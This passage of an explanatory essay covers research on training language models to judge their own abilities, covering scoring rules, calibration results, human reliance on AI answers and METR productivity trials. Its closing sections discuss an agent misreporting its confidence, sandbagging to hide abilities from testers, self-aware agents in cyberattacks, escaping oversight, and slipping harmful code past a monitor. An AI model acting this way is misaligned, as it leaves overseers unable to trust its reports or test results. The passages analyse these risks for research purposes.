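The algebra is sound, but it's less clear how much of models' actual guessing it explains. Santosh Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". An experiment that trained the same model under both kinds of scoring would be more convincing. OpenAI accepts in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. A test can change a model only if developers train on it or use it to choose between versions.

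Right-or-wrong scoring is also a better explanation for why models guess than for why they sound confident. If a grader checks only the year, "probably 1876" gets the same score as "1876". The confident tone more likely comes from preference training, which tends to reward stated confidence.

Penalties alone would not help a model like C, which answers too often because it can't identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. It also needs training in self-assessment.

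### Training on a record of successes and failures

To teach a model its limits, developers first need to find out what those limits are. Yang and colleagues had each model attempt every problem five times. They labelled a mathematics problem solvable if at least one attempt was right. Multiple-choice science questions are easier to guess correctly, so they required at least three right attempts for those. They then trained each model to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system.

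One way to do this is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model each problem with the correct choice and makes that choice more likely. Yang and colleagues tried this with the correct choice alone and with a written reason before it. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reason and makes its own choice, earning +1 if the choice is correct and −1 if it isn't. Their method, GRPO, generates several responses to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If every response makes the same choice, none scores above the average, so training began with problems on which the model's choices varied.

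These are the results for Qwen3-4B on mathematics. Macro F1 again measures self-assessment, and the last column compares problem-solving performance with the original model's.

| Training | Macro F1 | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on labels | 0.41 | 13% |
| Fine-tuning on labels with the model's own reasons | 0.65 | 95% |
| Fine-tuning on labels with a stronger model's reasons | 0.64 | 96% |
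| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% |

Fine-tuning on bare labels destroyed most of the ability the models were supposed to assess. Across six models, average performance fell to 34% of the original in mathematics and 20% in science. Perhaps training on one-word outputs taught the models to stop working through problems. Mixing ordinary problems into the training prevented the loss in Qwen3-4B and raised its macro F1 to 0.75.

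Yang and colleagues repeated the five attempts after training, so that a model couldn't look accurate merely because it had learned what it could do before training. After reinforcement learning, 4.5% of the labels had changed, compared with the 5.4% expected by chance from measuring the same ability twice. On this test, the training doesn't appear to have changed the models' abilities.

A model can estimate its overall success rate accurately and still misjudge which problems it can solve. After fine-tuning with a stronger model's reasons, Qwen3-4B chose to attempt 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a problem were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted them all. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were right. Its advantage was smaller in the largest model, Qwen3-14B, which did slightly better on science questions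 with fine-tuning on its own reasons than with reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that favour honest probabilities

A choice between solving and passing doesn't reveal how sure a model is. To train it to state its confidence as a percentage, developers need a proper scoring rule, which gives the model its best expected score when it states the true probability. Some sensible-looking rules encourage overconfidence instead. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, but stating 100% scores 0.70.

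The Brier score is proper because it squares the gap, but it has a loophole as a reward. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong with 0% confidence. Adding a point for a right answer closes the loophole. With confidence f, outcome o (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and probability p of being right:

Reward = o − (f − o)²

Expected reward = p² − (f − p)²

The second term disappears when f equals p, so the model does best by being honest. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also gains by giving its best answer. Yang and colleagues cite work by Damani and others that uses reinforcement learning to train calibrated confidence, but say that this work only partly checks whether the training preserves the model's ability to solve problems.

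Fine-tuning on yes-or-no labels can favour honest probabilities too, because it uses the same kind of penalty that makes base models calibrated.

A proper scoring rule rewards a model for reporting what it knows about its own accuracy, but doesn't give it that knowledge. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones does best by always stating its average accuracy, like agent A. Park and colleagues found something similar when they tested an existing method for training calibration on Qwen2.5 3B. The model's expected calibration error fell from 73% to 2%, but the area under its type 2 ROC curve rose only from 0.60 to 0.64. The starting error looks too high, since a model that is right 36% of the time would have an error of only 64% even if it always claimed to be certain. Even so, calibration improved much more than discrimination, as it does when people get feedback on their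 confidence.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) tried to train self-knowledge without labeled answers. Guided by a few checked examples, a small open model proposes 50 to 60 tasks that it classifies as feasible or infeasible for itself. It then classifies each task eight more times, and the reward is the share of those classifications that agree with the majority. If six of the eight are "feasible", the reward is 0.75.

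This reward doesn't depend on whether the model can do the task. A model that always judged itself able to multiply twelve-digit numbers would earn the full reward for that judgment, even if it got every product wrong. The models also raised their reward without improving their self-knowledge, such as by proposing tasks that were too easy or contained words that made agreement likely. Kale and Dhami added filters against repetitive tasks, strange wording and certain keywords, including "image" and "video".

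After 30 rounds, the share of self-generated tasks that Llama 3.1 8B judged consistently rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. Kale and Dhami report this as a 28% gain, relative to the starting figure. The gain is in the same kind of consistency that the training rewards.

On a more informative outside test of 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 rose from 56.1% to 63.1% and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 62.2% to 68.3%. If F1 measures how well a model spots the unanswerable questions, as it usually does, a model that called all 1,000 unanswerable would score 66.7%. The test also measures whether a model can tell if a question has an answer, so a high score wouldn't show that the model knew anything about itself.

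### Scoring the answer and the self-report together

Park and colleagues base their reward on what the model gets right. The model answers a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer. It earns one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matches whether it answered correctly.

Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and another for correctly saying "yes" or "no" when asked whether its answer is right. If the chance of a right answer is p, saying "yes" earns 2p points on average. Saying "no" always earns 1, because the model gets one point or the other. "Yes" is therefore better when p is above one half, which is also the threshold under Kalai and colleagues' penalty when a wrong answer loses 1 point. The model never gains by giving a wrong answer on purpose. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match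 between what the model said and whether it was right, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, which made its claims of ignorance correct.

Their training method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model and adds small random changes to the parameters of each. It scores the copies, moves the original towards the changes that did best, and repeats. They compared it with other methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B:

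| Training | Type 2 d′ | Accuracy on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning on its own record | 0.40 | 38.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.70 | 42.8% |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 41.9% |

ESMA also raised the area under the type 2 ROC curve, a more reliable measure than type 2 d′, from 0.67 to 0.75. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered twice as many questions correctly, had a type 2 d′ of about 0.95 without this training. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, ESMA also raised accuracy from 36% to 51%, so the training improved that model's answers as well as its self-judgment.

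### Transfer to new subjects

If training teaches a model something general about itself, the gain should carry over to subjects it wasn't trained on. In Yang and colleagues' tests of reinforcement learning, gains often did carry over. Two small Qwen3 models trained only on science scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics, almost as high as models trained on mathematics. When trained only on mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 on science, close to the 0.67 from training on science, but the 4-billion-parameter model scored only 0.51, compared with 0.64.

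Models trained on mathematics or science also made better choices about which programming problems to attempt, though they remained overconfident. Before training, the 1.7-billion-parameter model attempted all of them. After training on mathematics, it attempted 83% and could solve about 58%.

Park and colleagues found the same mixture of progress and overconfidence in other languages. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on English trivia and tested it in Chinese, where its type 2 d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29. But it got only 5.9% of the answers right, and its yes-or-no reports of whether it knew the answer were correct 8.4% of the time, so it must have claimed to know about 97% of the answers.

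In these cases, training made the model better at separating questions it could answer from those it couldn't, but did not teach it how often it would succeed on new material. A developer could correct that with a small set of answers from the new subject, marked right or wrong, provided the model gives a degree of confidence rather than only a yes or no.

### Whether the model has learned about itself

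A model could choose well just by learning which problems are hard for any AI system. Yang and colleagues tested for this on 722 programming problems by comparing each Qwen model with OLMoE, an unrelated model. A Qwen model's choices still correlated with its own success at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for how often OLMoE solved each problem. Its choices correlated with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09 after controlling for the Qwen model's own success.

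They also built a rule that passed on the problems OLMoE failed most often. The trained models' macro F1 was 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the rule's, even though the rule used 32 attempts by OLMoE at each problem and the models saw only the question.

So the training seems to teach something beyond general difficulty, but comparing against OLMoE is an easy test. Knowledge of a weakness that many AI systems share but OLMoE lacks would count as specific to Qwen. Comparing Qwen with an average over several strong models, including other Qwen models, would be a harder test.

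Park and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 1.5B facts about invented events, so general knowledge couldn't reveal which facts the model had learned. After they trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia, its type 2 d′ on the invented facts, a measure of how well it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't, rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

The other published figures make this result much weaker than it looks. The model answered 51.09% of these questions correctly, so a model that always said "no" when asked whether it knew the answer would have been accurate 48.91% of the time. The trained model was accurate 48.97% of the time. If all three published figures describe the same answers, it must have said "no" to nearly every question, and the 0.65 depends on very few "yes" answers.

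### Refusing too much and hedging everything

Park and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, an existing method that teaches a model to answer questions within its knowledge and decline the rest. By the method's own measure, average precision, a version of Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 15% to 93%. But its accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, and its type 2 d′ dropped from 0.44 to −0.24. Its claims about what it knew matched the results 78.5% of the time, slightly less than the 78.8% it would have got by always saying "no". The test used only one small model and a question format that R-Tuning was not designed for. Still, a developer who looked only at average precision would have missed the drops in accuracy and type 2 d′.

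Penalizing wrong answers can also make a model abstain too often if it underestimates its accuracy. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 92.8% of Yin and colleagues' exam questions correctly but underestimated its accuracy by about 68 percentage points. Suppose a right answer adds 1 point, a wrong answer subtracts 1, and abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. If it applied its low estimate of about 25% to every question, it would always abstain and score 0, whereas answering every question would give it an average of 92.8 − 7.2 = 85.6 points per 100 questions.

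Hedging becomes a problem when hedged answers are scored too leniently. Suppose "It may be 1876, but I'm not sure" earns full credit if the year is right and counts as an abstention if it is wrong. The model loses nothing by adding the same words to every answer, and its users can no longer tell which answers are doubtful. Asking the model for a probability and grading it with a proper scoring rule avoids this. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, precise probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation, and a model can also express doubt by leaving out a detail or asking a question.

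### Self-knowledge that goes out of date

A trained self-model describes the abilities a model had when developers labelled its successes and failures. Yang and colleagues simulated a large mismatch between self-model and ability by using choices trained for an 8-billion-parameter model to select which problems a 1.7-billion-parameter model should attempt. The share of problems the smaller model attempted exceeded its success rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 0.3 points when it used choices trained for itself.

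Using a model's self-knowledge to guide its learning also makes that self-knowledge outdated. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues used a trained model's choices to help pick medical exam questions it was likely to skip but that were not extremely hard. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on small sets of these questions raised its accuracy from 42% to about 56%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on all 50,000 available questions. After such a gain, the model would probably skip some questions it could now answer.

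Developers could repeat the labelling after every round of training. They could also leave self-assessment training until last, but this can erase what the model has just learned. When Park and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model that had learned the invented facts, its accuracy on them fell almost to zero before its self-assessment had measurably improved.

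## What accurate self-knowledge is worth when someone must rely on the answer

Self-assessment training takes effort and can damage a model's other abilities, so developers need some idea of what the result is worth. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do and on what a person can do instead of relying on the model.

### Putting a price on the estimate

Suppose a company has 100 tasks and can offer them to agent A, B or C from the discussion of measurement. A success earns the company $10, a failure costs it $30, and handing a task to someone else earns nothing. These stakes are ten times those of the exam that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, so an attempt is again worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Each agent would succeed at 70 of the tasks if it tried them all, but it attempts only those on which its confidence is above 75%.

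| Agent | Stated confidence | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| B | 95% on 60, 32.5% on 40 | 60 | 57 | 3 | $480 |
| C | 99% on 60, 80% on 40 | 100 | 70 | 30 | −$200 |

A makes the right decision given what it knows, because attempting everything would lose $200. Its 70% estimate is accurate, but it lacks discrimination, so it can't find the 60 tasks that are nearly safe. C can find them, since it rates them higher than the rest, but it lacks calibration. It loses $680 on the 40 tasks it rates at 80%, more than it earns on the others.

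A company that had C's record could overrule it and let it attempt only the tasks it rates at 99%, which would earn $480, the same as B. No such rule can help A. Discrimination is therefore worth more than calibration to someone who has a record and can set the cut-off. Calibration matters more on a new kind of task, when nobody yet knows that C succeeds on only 32.5% of the tasks it rates at 80%.

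The value of self-knowledge depends on how much a failure costs. If a failure cost $1, attempting a task would pay above about 9% confidence. All three agents would attempt everything and earn $670 each, so B's self-knowledge would earn it nothing extra. If a failure cost $200, attempting would pay only above 95.2%. B would hand over everything, while C would still attempt the 60 tasks it rates at 99% and lose $30, because that rating is four percentage points too high.

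The example also assumes that handing a task over is harmless. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for metacognition in AI systems, cites work by Shakarian and others on programs that sort items into categories. Detecting errors accurately can worsen such a program's overall results if it has no better category for the doubtful items. Suppose B's 40 doubtful tasks go to a trainee who succeeds at eight of them. The company would lose $880 on those tasks, compared with $680 if B had attempted them. A specialist who succeeds at 36 would earn the company $240, before her fee.

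### What readers infer from the wording

B's estimates are useful only if the person who acts on the answers sees them. If B writes all 100 answers in the same confident tone and the company relies on every one, it loses $200, just as it does with C.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of a model's confidence reaches the people who read its answers. They used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia, all since superseded. They measured the model's internal confidence in each answer by the probability of the chosen option on the exam questions and by P(True) on the trivia. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not its internal confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

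| Model | Area under the ROC curve, internal confidence | Area under the ROC curve, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Since a score of 0.5 is chance, readers recovered only 33% to 41% of the internal signal's advantage over guessing. They also tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at judging answers about it.

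The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions so that the models' internal confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which meant there were many doubtful answers that low confidence could flag. On the exam questions, they also chose the answer before asking the model to explain it, which encourages a one-sided defence.

In a second experiment, they varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers trusted longer explanations more, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare answers. Length can even mislead readers, since Althoubi found that models tend to write more about mathematics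 problems that are hard for them.

Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. They selected these cases afterwards from explanations with varied wording, so nobody in the study used a model whose wording always matched its confidence.

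Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' judgments of its answers to the exam questions, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. Participants answered after reading the model's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. In the company's position, they could at least have declined to act on it.

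Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why an explanation can sound more certain than the model's internal confidence would justify. Preference training may reward convincing explanations, or the model, after writing an answer, may continue with whatever text best fits it, much as people find extra merits in a choice they have just made. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

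### Developers who misjudged the effect of AI

Anyone deciding whether to use an AI system also needs to know how well they would do without it. In Ngai and Gilbert's reminder study, people who misjudged their memory set reminders at the wrong times. People who misjudge their own speed might similarly use AI at the wrong times.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

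The developers forecast the effect of AI before each task and estimated its overall effect after the study. Experts in economics and machine learning also made predictions. Applied to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the results were:

| Source | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' prediction | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' prediction | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
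| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and months of experience barely changed their minds.

One reason may be that nobody does the same task twice. A developer who finishes in two hours with AI doesn't find out how long the task would have taken without it. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some said this took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, though the trial didn't test that.

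The measured times came mostly from the developers' own reports on each task. The developers had written down the evidence that AI was slowing them down, but only the researchers compared the two sets of figures. The engineer's written predictions about her colleagues are useful because they, too, can show a pattern she hasn't noticed.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from 16 people working on large projects they knew extremely well, and say that AI might speed up work on small or unfamiliar ones. The size of the slowdown also depends on the analysis. Average times were 34% longer with AI, but the 19% figure adjusts for the AI tasks being somewhat harder.

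METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a new experiment, begun in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first study (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for new recruits (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals are consistent with no effect.

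METR doesn't trust these figures either. Developers kept some tasks out of the experiment because they expected AI to speed them up, which probably removed some of the tasks on which AI helps most. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), many developers also ran AI agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is hard to define. In a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data provide very little evidence of how much.

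A reanalysis of the new data suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimates a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This is one blogger's analysis of data with the same selection problem. Developers could also be overrating the size of the benefit, and METR still regards their reports of very large speedups as unreliable.

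### Judging a score earned with AI

When AI supplies an answer, people may also misjudge whether that answer is right. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5. Their confidence in each answer only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.62.

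The second study offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment and included people who worked without AI.

| Group | People | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

AI raised people's scores from 9.7 to 13.3 out of 20 and their estimates of those scores by about as much, so the overestimate hardly changed. But a higher score leaves less room for overestimation, so AI users could still have a stronger tendency to overrate themselves.

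Overestimating one's accuracy does damage only when it pushes the estimate past the cut-off for acting. People with AI thought that 86% of their answers were right, when 67% were. People without it overestimated by the same 19 percentage points, thinking that 68% were right when 49% were. Under the company's payoffs, someone who applied these averages would act on all 20 answers with AI and lose about $68, but would act on none without it.

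Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared among AI users in the first study. This is hard to interpret because 55% of those users scored 14, 15 or 16. Many said they copied the question into the chat and trusted the reply, so their scores partly measured GPT-4o's ability rather than their own. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21.

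*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, found no sign that AI use distorts self-assessment. Participants predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. Those who had not used AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 of a question on average, and those who had used it without added feedback or reward did so by 0.53. The differences in prediction error among the study's five groups could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in how well participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Six questions per person is very few for measuring that separation, and the analysis excluded over 40% of participants because they got everything right or everything wrong.

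*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) collects studies in which instant, fluent answers removed the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their work. The mechanism is plausible, but because the review focuses on negative effects, it naturally gathers studies that found them.

People can also lose by trusting AI too little. Those who overrate their own judgment will turn down better advice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), low performers relied on an AI system less than high performers, even though they spent longer on the tasks and had more to gain from its advice.

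### Agents that know their limits and misreport them

So far, the agents have stated whatever confidence they had, but an agent can also know its abilities and report something else. The engineer might know that she offends people and still tell an interviewer that she gets on with everyone.

Suppose B's developer earns $1 for every task B attempts and trains B to state 95% confidence on all 100 tasks. The developer earns $40 more, but the company goes from earning $480 to losing $200. B's internal estimates may be as accurate as before, but the company can no longer see them.

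The company can catch this by checking the results of, say, 20 new tasks of the same mixture and raising an alarm if four or more failed. About 2% of such checks would wrongly flag an agent that really succeeded 95% of the time, and about 89% would catch B. The check doesn't depend on why the figure is wrong, so it works equally well when the agent is honestly overconfident.

An agent that hides an ability by failing on purpose, known as sandbagging, is hard to detect because a poor test result shows what the agent did, which may be less than it can do. Overconfidence makes a sandbagging model miss the score it is aiming for, which gives testers a clue. A model with an accurate picture of its abilities could hit that score, and testers would lose the clue. They would then need results from situations where the agent has a reason to succeed or can't tell that it is being tested.

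Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used the probabilities that models stated, and that a model's decisions might follow some other estimate. In their contract experiment, the stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, but they might not do so when a model has something to gain by misreporting.

### Self-knowledge in an agent with bad aims

Accurate self-knowledge helps an agent choose when to act, whatever it is trying to do. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model instructed to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step can alert the defenders, so a model that can predict its failures is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that can't.

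Suppose the 100 tasks are attempts to break into computer systems, and the defenders shut the agent down after its first failure. If each agent works through its chosen targets in random order, the average number of successes before the first failure is:

Successes / (failures + 1)

B has 57 successes and 4 failures, or about 14 successes per failure, while C has 70 successes and 31 failures, or about two per failure. They are equally skilled, and the ratios differ only because B doesn't try the 40 doubtful targets. If nobody stopped either of them, C would do more damage because it succeeds more often. Self-knowledge therefore adds most to the danger when a failure leads to discovery.

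Barkan and colleagues see the same risk in an AI system that tries to gather resources or escape human oversight. They think poor self-knowledge limits several of these risks in the models they tested.

Overconfidence is a weak safeguard against human misuse. A criminal who knew C's track record could tell it to attack only the targets it rates at 99%, and would get the same results as with B. A model that can't tell its likely successes from its likely failures, like A, gives better protection because no confidence cut-off can get around this. But developers have good reasons to fix that weakness, since it also makes the model less useful to everyone else.

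Barkan and colleagues propose measuring the risk directly, in tests where models try to slip harmful code past a monitoring system. If the models first estimated their chances of success, researchers could see how well the models recognise an opportunity that would work.
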